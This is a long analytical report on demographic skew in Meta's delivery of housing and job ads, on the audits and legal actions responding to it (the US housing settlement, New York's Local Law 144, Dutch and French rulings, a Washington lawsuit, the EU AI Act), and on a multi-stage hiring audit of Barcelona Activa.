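A variance of 10% is a fairly loose limit. If the eligible ratios are 50% for each gender, an ad with 60% of its impressions among men and 40% among women just meets this limit. Women's exposure is then two-thirds of men's, well below the four-fifths benchmark. At the 5% limit, the split would be 55 to 45, a ratio of 0.82. Small groups have even less protection. If Hispanic users make up 10% of an eligible audience and an ad never appears to any of them, the variance can be exactly 10%, which is within the limit.

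Calculating variance separately for gender and race can also miss a gap, as in Dwork and Ilvento's example of the new mothers. If Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of an eligible audience, an ad shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, would have zero variance for both gender and race. Ebadolahi lists the lack of protection for combinations of traits among the system's shortcomings.

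Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the firm's fees. For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Guidehouse received a scrambled identifier, the ad's dates, and the counts of past and actual impressions by gender and estimated race. It recalculated the variance and coverage from these totals. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that its results matched Meta's exactly, as expected, because it had applied the same formula to the same numbers.

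Besides repeating the arithmetic, Guidehouse tested Meta's procedures for sampling people and estimating race. It had no records of individual users, so it ran the procedures on 10 million artificial users and 10,000 artificial ads. The test led Meta to discover a fault that had made some samples too small. In its June 2024 report, Guidehouse also found that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because their advertisers had chosen a second category, such as credit. Meta still met the targets when Guidehouse included those ads.

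The reviewer, Guidehouse, could not check the impression counts independently. It ran no test ads, and according to Imana and colleagues it received no information on costs. The settlement entitled it to request anything it needed to verify the targets, with a court to settle disputes. But the targets covered neither cost nor the number of people reached. Guidehouse was auditing one component and was not hired to determine whether more people were seeing housing ads.

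### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tried to answer that question by running the same ad with and without the system. An advertiser turns the system on by declaring that an ad is for housing. Leaving that declaration off real housing ads would have broken Meta's rules, so the researchers instead added it to ads for a hair product, golf, two colleges, insurance and a financial product. They expected some of these ads to have a strong skew, which would make any correction easy to see.

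Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Its audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers inferred race from region, as in the 2019 experiments. Testing six ads on three audience samples, separately for race and gender, produced 36 pairs.

The system reduced the racial skew. Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system, but with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less gender skew to correct, since gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

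But the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average when the system was on, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. These figures largely describe the same change, since reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. Advertisers paid for the correction, but Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could share the cost by changing how it calculates an ad's value or sets its price.

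The results were worse for the categories that Meta had added voluntarily. The researchers ran the hair-product ad again, with employment and credit labels, and repeated the test on three audiences:

| Label on the hair-product ad | Black users' share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The researchers estimated the eligible ratio for Black users at 42%. The ads with employment and credit labels therefore had a variance above 10%, not much better than with no system. These results cover only one product, so they don't establish how well the system works for job ads in general, but they do mean that the housing results are a poor guide to job ads. Imana and colleagues called on Meta to publish the targets it uses for the voluntary categories.

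The evaluation's estimate of the eligible ratios is partly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's figures, so they used the average delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the system as the baseline. An ad will tend to look close to a baseline calculated from ads like it. If the system had consistently shown too few ads to Black users, the baseline would have included the same error.

Meta's matching figures provide a separate check on the estimated eligible ratios. Meta matched white voters and women on the uploaded lists to accounts at higher rates than Black voters and men. The matched people were about 43% Black and 45% male, close to the estimated ratios of 42% and 45%. A large error is therefore unlikely, although the matching figures do not account for how many ads each person received.

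A second weakness is that the two ads in a pair targeted different audiences to avoid bidding against each other. Other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than the other. Testing each ad on three samples reduces the risk that this explains the results, but doesn't remove it. The researchers also didn't swap the regions for Black and white voters, because doing so would have doubled the cost and had made little difference in earlier work.

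Finally, none of the ads was for housing. An ad for golf or a hair product may need more correction than an ad for an apartment, and a larger correction probably costs more. A housing label might also affect delivery in ways unrelated to the system. Limiting who sees an ad will usually raise its price, so the direction of the results is plausible. But the 9.82% and 12.02% figures come from small campaigns for other products and should not be read as the cost for a typical landlord.

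### Meeting the targets without helping anyone

Even if Meta's system worked perfectly by the settlement's standards, more people might not see housing ads. Imana and colleagues identify three reasons.

The settlement counts impressions instead of people. In the earlier example, where 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero if the eligible audience is half men and half women. If the settlement counted people, women would make up 1 of 101 and the variance would be about 49%, almost the highest possible. Repeating an ad has some value, since people often miss it the first time, but showing it to one woman a hundredth time does nothing for the women who have never seen it.

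Coverage also gives every ad equal weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. To find out how much this could matter, the researchers took about 33,000 political ads from 2024 with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target for race allows about 19% of ads with over 1,000 impressions to have a variance above 10%. If those were the 19% of political ads with the most impressions, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random.

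There is no evidence that Meta exempts large ads in this way, and political ads are only a stand-in for housing ads. Near the bottom of the size range, Guidehouse's figures suggest the opposite, since coverage was higher for ads with over 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. That would be expected if a longer run gives the system more chances to correct itself. But these figures don't show whether the pattern holds for ads with a million impressions. Guidehouse had impression counts for each ad, so it could have checked whether the biggest ads were the ones that missed the limit.

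The third problem is that nothing in the settlement prevents **leveling down**. If an ad would have reached 600 men and 400 women, reaching 400 of each would meet an equal target, although no woman would gain anything.

Something similar happened with the hair-product ad. In four of its six pairs, fewer people in both groups saw the ad when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other had no corresponding gain. Imana and colleagues later corrected an error in the figures for men and said it did not affect their conclusions. Six small tests of one ad cannot show how common this is, but an auditor who had only the variance figures would have recorded all of the racial results as improvements.

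### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method to find out whether the loss of reach was avoidable. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the total reach with that of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 pairs.

In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group and cost less per person. One plausible explanation is that Meta's software could look for the cheapest viewers within each group without having to raise bids to move impressions from one group to another. Advertisers can also easily understand the spending on each group, whereas Meta does not tell them when its system has changed a bid or by how much.

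The comparison shows that Meta's system was not the cheapest way to reach these audiences, but it doesn't prove that budget splitting is fairer. The paper gives no variance figures for the split campaigns. Equal budgets also do not guarantee equal exposure. If women cost more to reach, as Lambrecht and Tucker concluded, $5 will reach fewer women than men. Imana and colleagues do not present the method as a finished solution.

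Splitting a budget by demographic group would also be hard for an ordinary employer. Meta does not allow job advertisers to target by gender, and most employers could not sort an audience by race even if they were allowed to. Covering two genders, four racial groups and six age bands would take 48 campaigns. Imana and colleagues therefore propose that Meta split budgets on advertisers' behalf, using the estimates it already makes. Meta has tools that divide budgets automatically for commercial reasons, so engineering is probably not the main obstacle.

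The settlement allowed Meta and the Justice Department to ask the court for changes, which could have included a target for the number of people reached or a rule against reducing an ad's total audience. These changes would have applied only to housing ads, because the agreement did not cover job ads. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

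## What hiring-audit law covers, and who answers for ad delivery

The settlement behind Meta's second repair set targets for housing ads only. For hiring, New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to commission a bias audit of their screening software and publish the results. The law covers only screening, which comes after ad delivery. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France, and a civil rights group in Washington, D.C., have instead tried to hold Meta responsible for who sees an ad.

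### The tools that New York audits

New York City bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the official page on the law from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. They must also make information about the audit public and notify candidates. The department has enforced these rules since July 5, 2023.

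The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's implementing rule limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law probably doesn't apply to a manager who gives a software score and an interview equal weight, even if the score leads to many rejections.

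For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates the impact ratio in the usual way, from selection rates. Many tools only give scores, so the rule provides a second measure:

**scoring rate = share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample**

**impact ratio = a group's scoring rate ÷ the highest group's scoring rate**

Suppose the software scores the 200 men and 50 women who applied for the warehouse job, and 100 of the men and 25 of the women score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer may interview only the 25 highest scorers. If 24 of them are men, 12% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.17. The published ratio would still be 1.0, because it compares the shares of men and women who score above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses for interviews.

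The auditor must repeat the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The city's requirement to test combinations goes beyond the housing settlement, in which Meta's targets treated gender and race separately. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

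### Who is in the denominator

The rule defines a candidate for employment as someone who has applied for a specific position. In the warehouse example, 10,000 women were eligible, the platform showed the ad to 1,000 of them, and 50 applied. The auditor counts only those 50 women. The 9,000 who never saw the ad left no record with the employer or the software vendor, so they cannot lower the women's selection rate. The platform's software also ranks people by a kind of score, but the law doesn't cover it because the ranking happens before anyone has applied.

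Ad delivery can also remove a group from the impact ratios. The rule lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the audit must still report that category's numbers. Suppose a group is 5% of the people eligible for a job, and its members are a third as likely as everyone else to see the ad. If people who see the ad apply at equal rates, the group will be about 1.7% of applicants, and the auditor does not have to calculate an impact ratio for it.

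The data may also come from several employers at once, as in the city's own example of a vendor giving the auditor historical records from several customers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that merging such records blurs the differences between positions, and even between employers. Suppose that a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at one company, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. Each company has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the merged records show 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women passing, a ratio of 1.0. Calculating the ratio for each position would fix this, but it would still count only people who applied.

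The arithmetic is simple enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program their auditing firm built to do this, and they list data reliability among the problems they met. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, however, that the rules largely leave open how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

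### Few audits, and few penalties

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and transparency notices from 13. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its software is in scope, and one that decides it isn't has nothing to publish. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. That may be because the tools were fair, but an employer with a poor result also has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply to it.

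More audits have since come to light, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) examined 116 of them in *Auditing the Audits*. We still don't know how many audits should exist, for the reason Wright and colleagues gave.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. His staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city's department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's checks, according to a note by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises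 Improvements*.

Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and perhaps more honest decisions about scope. It won't change what an audit counts.

### The Dutch decision on job ads

The European cases grew out of tests by Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain. It placed ads for real jobs on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, mostly to find out whether men and women would see different ads. Across the countries tested, men saw 90.9% of the ads for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of the ads for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

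Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses complaints under the country's equal treatment laws. On February 18, 2025, the institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, whether or not the company intended it.

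*The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited discrimination*, by the complainants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira, explains the Institute's reasoning. Showing job ads to users is a service, so the company that provides it must not discriminate. The test results created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to refute and did not. The Institute held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and to take "neutralizing measures", and that Meta had not shown that it met this duty.

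Shifting the burden matters because the evidence has a weakness. Mechanics and preschool teachers need different qualifications, and men and women may apply for the two jobs at different rates regardless of who sees the ads. The lumber and supermarket ads of 2019 raised the same difficulty. An outside group can't resolve it without Meta's records, and the Institute asked Meta to explain the gap rather than requiring Global Witness to do so. This seems a sensible way to deal with evidence that only one side holds. But because Meta lost for failing to show that its system was free of prohibited discrimination, the ruling did not establish how much of the gap Meta's software had caused.

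In *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Dotto reports for CNN that, according to the ruling, Meta acknowledged that gender can be one of the data points in its algorithm. Meta declined to comment on the decision. When CNN asked about the tests in 2023, a spokesperson said that advertisers may not target job ads by gender, a restriction that also applies in the Netherlands and France. That restriction covers targeting, but Global Witness had found the skew in delivery. Dotto also quotes a campaigner who called it "outrageous" that Meta had changed its algorithm for such ads in the United States but not elsewhere.

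The Institute said that Facebook must revise the algorithm, but its decisions are not legally binding. If the matter goes to court, judges will have to consider its findings. A Dutch lawyer told CNN that fines from the data protection regulator, or orders to change particular algorithms, could follow. MediaLaws reported that the complainants were considering further steps and were open to working with Meta.

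### France reaches the same result

France's Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, also finding indirect discrimination. Global Witness had brought the case with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). The watchdog found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translated in HRD, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*).

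Meta publicly rejected the decision in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The French decision isn't binding either, so neither body can force Meta to change how it delivers job ads. Only a court or a regulator with stronger powers could do that.

### The Washington lawsuit over college ads

A court in Washington may eventually issue orders about how Meta delivers college ads. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation based there, sued the company over this on February 11, 2025. The Center's main evidence is the study in which Imana and colleagues found that ads for for-profit colleges reached a larger share of Black users than ads for similar public colleges.

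The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) concerns ad delivery, in which "Meta alone" decides who in the target audience receives an ad. It alleges that Meta bases delivery partly on users' race or close substitutes for it. It also alleges that the system's effect on Black users would make it unlawful even if its design were neutral.

The complaint alleges that Meta collects data through which race could enter the system. Facebook allegedly records which groups a user joins, including some with names like "Common Black College Application". Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, allegedly registered clicks about students' ethnicity. The experiments with paired ads could not show which data the delivery system had used.

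The complaint also cites an ad that ProPublica wrote about in 2019. The Muslim Public Affairs Council had advertised a summer internship with a picture of six young men and women. The audience was 73% men, although far more women than men apply to the program. Facebook usually argues that delivery follows people's interests, but here it seems to have gone against them. This was only one ad, though, and the people who normally apply may hear of the internship in other ways.

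The D.C. Human Rights Act forbids discrimination in places of public accommodation, which it defines broadly enough to include businesses that have no premises and charge no fee. The Center argues that Facebook and Instagram are such places and that personalized ads are part of the service users receive in exchange for their data. It also argues that violating the Human Rights Act in a dealing between a merchant and a consumer violates D.C.'s Consumer Protection Procedures Act. The Center separately claims, under the consumer law alone, that Meta misleads users by promising them relevant ads while choosing some ads partly by race.

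Judge Yvonne Williams denied Meta's request to dismiss the case on July 24, 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*. At this stage a judge has to assume that the factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would add up to a violation, so the order is not a finding that Meta's system discriminates. Brody (2025), who used to lead the legal team that developed the case, writes in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* that the court held this to be "archetypal" discrimination, but the judge applied the word to the Center's allegation.

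The order does settle some points about who can be made to answer for ad delivery, at least for now.

Meta argued that the Center hadn't identified any particular consumers who could sue, or stated in its complaint how many Black users in the District had received the ads. The judge found that suing on behalf of Black Facebook and Instagram users there was enough. The number of those users who lost anything is a question for later in the case.

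Meta also wanted the court to apply a narrower provision of the Human Rights Act, which forbids publishing an ad indicating that a business will refuse people service. None of the college ads did that. But the judge held that the provision did not apply, because the Center's complaint was about who received the ads, not their wording.

A plaintiff claiming disparate impact must identify a specific practice and connect it to the disparity. The judge accepted the ad delivery algorithm as that practice. The researchers could not tell which stage of delivery had caused the gap between the college ads, so the case might have ended there if the court had required the Center to name the stage.

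Meta argued last that Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what others post, barred the suit because advertisers had made the ads. The judge followed an earlier ruling by the same court that the protection covers only harm originating in particular third-party content. The alleged harm here came from Meta's own steering of the ads, so Section 230 did not bar the suit, even though there would have been nothing to steer without the colleges' ads.

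### What a trial would have to decide

According to Brody, Meta maintains that it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies even out at scale. Brody responds by citing *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court case on segregated railways. The railway could not defend its treatment of a Black passenger by arguing that, on average, it served passengers like him. By the same reasoning, Meta could not withhold a public college's ad from a Black user because other Black users had clicked on it less.

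The comparison with a railway is strong where Meta predicts one person's behaviour from that of others of the same race, and weaker for the allocation of ad slots. A railway can offer every passenger a seat in any carriage, but Facebook can't show every ad to everyone, so it has to choose on some basis. Users who aren't shown an ad also don't know there was one to ask for. A court would need to decide which grounds for choosing are acceptable, a question the order on the motion to dismiss did not have to settle.

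The parties would also have to argue about what caused the results. The complaint says that competition from other advertisers can't explain them, because each pair of ads ran at the same time for the same audience. That doesn't fully rule out competition, since the same rival bids can affect a strong ad and a weak one differently. Meta's auction records could show whether they did. Outside researchers have never had those records, but a plaintiff whose case survives a motion to dismiss can demand evidence from the other side. Federal investigators demanded evidence from Meta before the housing settlement, according to the Equal Rights Center, and also ran their own tests of its algorithms.

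Meta's answer to the complaint was due on August 14, 2025. As of September 1, 2026, *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*, the case page of the Center's lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, still described the claims as allegations and reported no outcome.

### Job ads in the EU's AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists the uses that the Act treats as high-risk. Under employment, it includes systems intended for recruitment or selection, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", as well as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act therefore puts ad targeting, which happens before anyone applies, in the same category as the screening tools that New York audits.

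People could dispute whether this covers all of Meta's ad delivery. Someone could read the phrase as covering only the tools an employer uses to pick its audience. Meta could also say that it intends its delivery system for ads in general, not for recruitment. Neither reading seems very natural, since Meta asks advertisers to declare their job ads and already handles them under separate rules, but regulators and courts will have to decide.

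Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. For employment systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, without review by an outside body. It must manage foreseeable risks, check its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and monitor the system once it is in use. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties, including human oversight. An employer is the deployer of its own résumé software, but it is much less clear that buying an ad makes it a deployer of Facebook's delivery system.

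These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, the date that *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* gives, but the EU has reportedly postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act has no equivalent of an impact ratio, so a provider could test its delivery system thoroughly and still choose a measure, such as the accuracy of its click predictions for men and women, that does not show who saw the job.

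### The warehouse job under each approach

| Approach | Who answers | What it examines | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer or employment agency | How a tool treats applicants | Published ratios, with no minimum |
| Dutch and French decisions | Meta | Who saw test ads for jobs | Findings of indirect discrimination, not binding |
| Washington lawsuit | Meta | Who saw paired college ads | Claims allowed to proceed, nothing proven |
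| EU AI Act | Mainly the provider | The provider's own assessment | Duties not yet in force |

In the warehouse example, the platform showed the ad to 40% of eligible men and 10% of eligible women, but a New York audit of the screening software would report a ratio of 1.0. The audit requirement still has advantages over a law that only required employers to be fair. The employer would know what to calculate, when to do it and where to publish it, and anyone could check whether it had done so.

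A body that reasoned like the Dutch Institute would first ask Meta to explain the gap between 40% and 10%. If the software had learned that women seldom click on warehouse jobs, that would be the stereotyping that the Institute wants Meta to neutralize. If retailers had instead outbid the employer for women's attention, as Lambrecht and Tucker suspected in their field test, women would miss the job just as often, but it is doubtful whether a duty to look for stereotypes would cover a difference in price. The disparate-impact claim in Washington might cover it, because the practice it challenges is the whole delivery algorithm. Meta could then try to justify the auction as a reasonable way to allocate a limited number of slots.

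The European findings and the Washington complaint also don't specify what a lawful audience would look like. The Institute asks for neutralizing measures, and the Equal Rights Center asks for an injunction, damages and relief that prevents future discrimination. Someone would still have to define the eligible audience, set a limit on the skew, and decide whether Meta or the advertiser pays for the correction. The US housing settlement defined the audience and set a limit, but it still allowed Meta to meet its targets while fewer people saw the ads.

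All three proceedings are against Meta, not an employer or a college. That is reasonable for delivery, since advertisers can't see the auction. But an employer that used a tiny budget and asked only for conversions might have widened the gap itself. New York's law has the opposite problem because it puts the duty on employers, who can't find out which eligible people never saw their ads.

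## Barcelona's public employment agency: an audit of seven hiring stages

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, tried to follow candidates from one hiring stage to the next at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which finds candidates for local employers. The audit, published in August 2026, covers about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Neither New York's bias audits nor the cases against Meta follow candidates between stages.

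Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a candidate the agency considered for twenty jobs can appear twenty times. The percentages below are therefore shares of records, not of people. A record can include the candidate's sex, age, country of origin and education; the job's sector, salary band and hours; and a status of registered, matched, shortlisted, hired or discarded.

Women and men did about equally well overall, but the agency shortlisted women less often for full-time jobs and for jobs paying more than €15,000. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the software alone would have missed these disparities. That is probably true, but an audit of the shortlisting step alone would have found most of them.

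### The seven stages and their records

When an employer sends in a vacancy, one analyst at the agency handles it until the shortlist is ready. The analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.

| Stage | What happens | In the audit's data | Not recorded or not available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | Employer sets the requirements, pay and hours | Sector, salary band, hours | Any set procedure for checking the requirements for discrimination |
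| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes the vacancy | Nothing | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Keywords | Analyst turns the requirements into search terms | Nothing | The terms chosen |
| 4. Search | Analyst runs the search on TalentClue | Nothing | The filters used, and how the software matches and ranks people |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns matching profiles | Candidates matched | Candidates left out |
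| 6. Shortlisting | Analyst reviews the profiles and picks some | Candidates shortlisted or discarded | The reasons |
| 7. Employer's choice | Employer interviews and decides | Some hires | Systematic data on what employers decided |

TalentClue lets an analyst filter candidates by sex and age. Barcelona Activa tells job seekers on its web page *Access to job offers* that it does not handle vacancies with age or gender criteria, except where a subsidy is tied to hiring people of a certain age. The agency kept no record of the filters, so nobody can check whether analysts followed that policy.

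The vendor also didn't tell the agency or the auditors how its search works or whether it had tested the search for fairness. TalentClue might look for exact words or for profiles with a similar meaning. It is unclear whether the search used machine learning.

The most serious gap is at stage 5. If the search returned most of the suitable men but few of the suitable women, an analyst could still shortlist equal shares of the men and women it returned and pass an audit, as the screening program did in the warehouse example. An auditor would need to know who the search had left out to discover this. Rerunning the old searches could reveal this, but the agency hadn't saved the search terms either. A candidate who never applied for anything and never came up in a search may not appear in the data at all.

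The agency's current rules for employers, Barcelona Activa's *Protocolo para la gestión de las ofertas*, address some of the gaps at the start and end of the hiring process. They forbid discriminatory terms in vacancies and require employers to report the result of each selection. An employer that doesn't report results may be unable to post new vacancies for three months. The rules date from 2026, after the audit period, and don't require analysts to save their search terms or a list of the people a search excluded.

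### An even total and uneven shortlists

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shares are enough to calculate an impact ratio:

**(49.8 ÷ 51.5) ÷ (50.2 ÷ 48.5) = 0.93**

That is comfortably above the four-fifths benchmark. The shortlisting rates look worse for women in several kinds of job:

| Records compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
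|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The salary figures can cover only some of the records. Analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men overall, a higher rate than in any of the three salary bands, so many other records must have no salary band and a higher shortlisting rate for men.

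Women also trailed men in the younger age groups, with ratios between 0.87 and 0.94. Women aged 46 to 55 trailed men of their own age, but not necessarily younger women, since their age group had the highest shortlisting rate of all. Galdón-Clavell nonetheless describes them as facing a compounded disadvantage.

Women's share of candidates fell significantly between matching and shortlisting in four of the 20 sectors. It fell by 12.4 percentage points in real estate and architecture, 6.8 in industry and metalworking, 4.4 in energy and 2.9 in logistics and trading. In healthcare, where women were already 70.7% of the matched candidates, their share rose by 4.9 points.

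The vacancies matched with women also had a lower average minimum salary, at €16,492 compared with €17,639 for men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of the 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12. The largest gap, €2,012, was in internet and technology. Galdón-Clavell rightly takes these gaps within sectors as evidence that the choice of sector does not explain the whole difference, but the comparison does not adjust for hours. If the salaries are not full-time equivalents and women's matches included more part-time jobs, shorter hours would explain some of the difference.

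Candidates recorded as non-binary or "other" had the lowest ratio, at 0.295. There were only 285 such records, and analysts shortlisted ten of them. The agency sent none of the 285 to employers, but it sent only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates. That rate would predict one or two from a group this size, so zero could easily be chance. The low shortlisting rate is harder to attribute to chance, and Galdón-Clavell treats it as indicative.

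### How few hires there were

The overall result is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on a small number of hires. If the agency had sent employers all candidates' records at the 0.518% rate for Spanish candidates, about 2,600 of the 497,000 records would have reached them over five years, and employers presumably did not hire everyone they were sent. The numbers are similarly small in Barcelona Activa's annual social responsibility report, *Memòria de Responsabilitat Social 2020*, which lists 631 job and internship placements by its talent service that year, although the pandemic made 2020 unusual and the audit's data may not cover the same placements.

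With 2,500 hires, chance alone could move women's share by about two percentage points in either direction, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.86 to 1.01. There were perhaps twenty times as many shortlisted records, which makes a gap of the same size much easier to detect. Sample size therefore partly explains why the gaps in shortlisting were highly significant and the gap in hiring was not.

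The count of hires is also incomplete because Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect employers' decisions. The women's share of 49.8% covers only the hires the agency learned about, and it could be too high or too low if employers were more likely to report some kinds of hire than others.

### Breaking results down, or following them across stages

Galdón-Clavell calls the contrast between the even total and the uneven shortlists a direct comparison of what model-only audits miss. The paper assumes that a model-only audit would examine the step from registered to hired, and lists five disparities it would have missed: the gaps in mid-salary and full-time shortlisting, the lower-paid matches, the gap for women aged 46 to 55, and the absence of people over 55.

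But the step from registered to hired includes the search, the analyst's choice and the employer's decision, so its figure is the most end-to-end in the audit and does not measure a model's output alone. TalentClue's output is the list of profiles at stage 5, and auditing it would have required the missing record of excluded candidates. The paper therefore contains no model-only audit to compare with the rest. It also suggests that the agency would have passed an audit under Local Law 144, but that law requires a calculation for the tool, not for everything between registration and hiring.

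In Barcelona the whole path looked fair but one stage didn't, which is the reverse of the warehouse example. An investigator who followed the "bottom line" approach of the US Uniform Guidelines would probably have stopped at the ratio of 0.93.

Two separate techniques are involved here. An auditor can **break down** the results of one stage, for example by salary or hours. An auditor can also **follow** a group across stages and compare its share at each. Most of the Barcelona findings needed only the first:

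| Finding | What an auditor needed |
|---|---|
| Gap for mid-salary jobs | Shortlisting records, by salary |
| Gap for full-time jobs | Shortlisting records, by hours |
| Gap for women aged 46–55 | Shortlisting records, by age |
| Women's falling share in four sectors | Shortlisting records, by sector |
| Women's lower-paid matches | Matching records, with salaries |
| Nobody over 55 | Any stage's records, and labour-force statistics |

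The fall in women's share by sector looks like a finding that required several stages, because it compares matched candidates with shortlisted ones. But those are just the people who entered the shortlisting stage and the people who passed it. In real estate and architecture, women's share fell from 27.0% to 14.6%, which gives

**(14.6 ÷ 27.0) ÷ (85.4 ÷ 73.0) = 0.46**

This is the ordinary impact ratio for shortlisting in that sector, and is far worse than any of the ratios by salary or hours. The same calculation for healthcare gives men a ratio of 0.78, which is below the four-fifths benchmark. In both sectors, shortlisting increases the share of the sex that already dominates the candidates.

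An auditor of shortlisting also wouldn't always have needed a breakdown to find a gap. In 2017 the overall gap between men and women was about 6.5 percentage points, and Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that an audit that year would have reported it.

Before shortlisting, women's share of the agency's real estate and architecture candidates was already 26 points below their share of that sector's workforce. Shortlisting then lowered their share by another 12.4 points. An audit of shortlisting alone would have missed the first, larger gap. However, the agency's sectors only approximately match the official ones, and the first gap may reflect the jobs on offer or the people who came to the agency.

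The other case concerns country of origin:

| Candidates | Shortlisted | Sent to employers | Ratio at shortlisting | Ratio when sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10.27% | 0.518% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Other EU | 5.80% | 0.200% | 0.565 | 0.386 |
| Non-EU | 6.48% | 0.077% | 0.631 | 0.149 |

An audit of shortlisting alone would have found a large gap for non-EU candidates, but not that the gap became much larger at the next stage. This would be the audit's best argument for following candidates across stages if the numbers were reliable. The paper puts the non-EU group at 242 people. One person out of 242 would be 0.41%, so the 0.077% must come from a different count. Galdón-Clavell calls the results on origin indicative and notes that the audit could not account for language skills or the recognition of foreign qualifications.

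It is also unclear why the agency sent employers only about one in twenty of the shortlisted Spanish candidates. The paper describes the shortlist as what the employer receives. Under the 2026 rules, analysts send a CV only after checking that the person is interested, is available and agrees. If analysts made similar checks before 2022, many candidates may have dropped out at that point.

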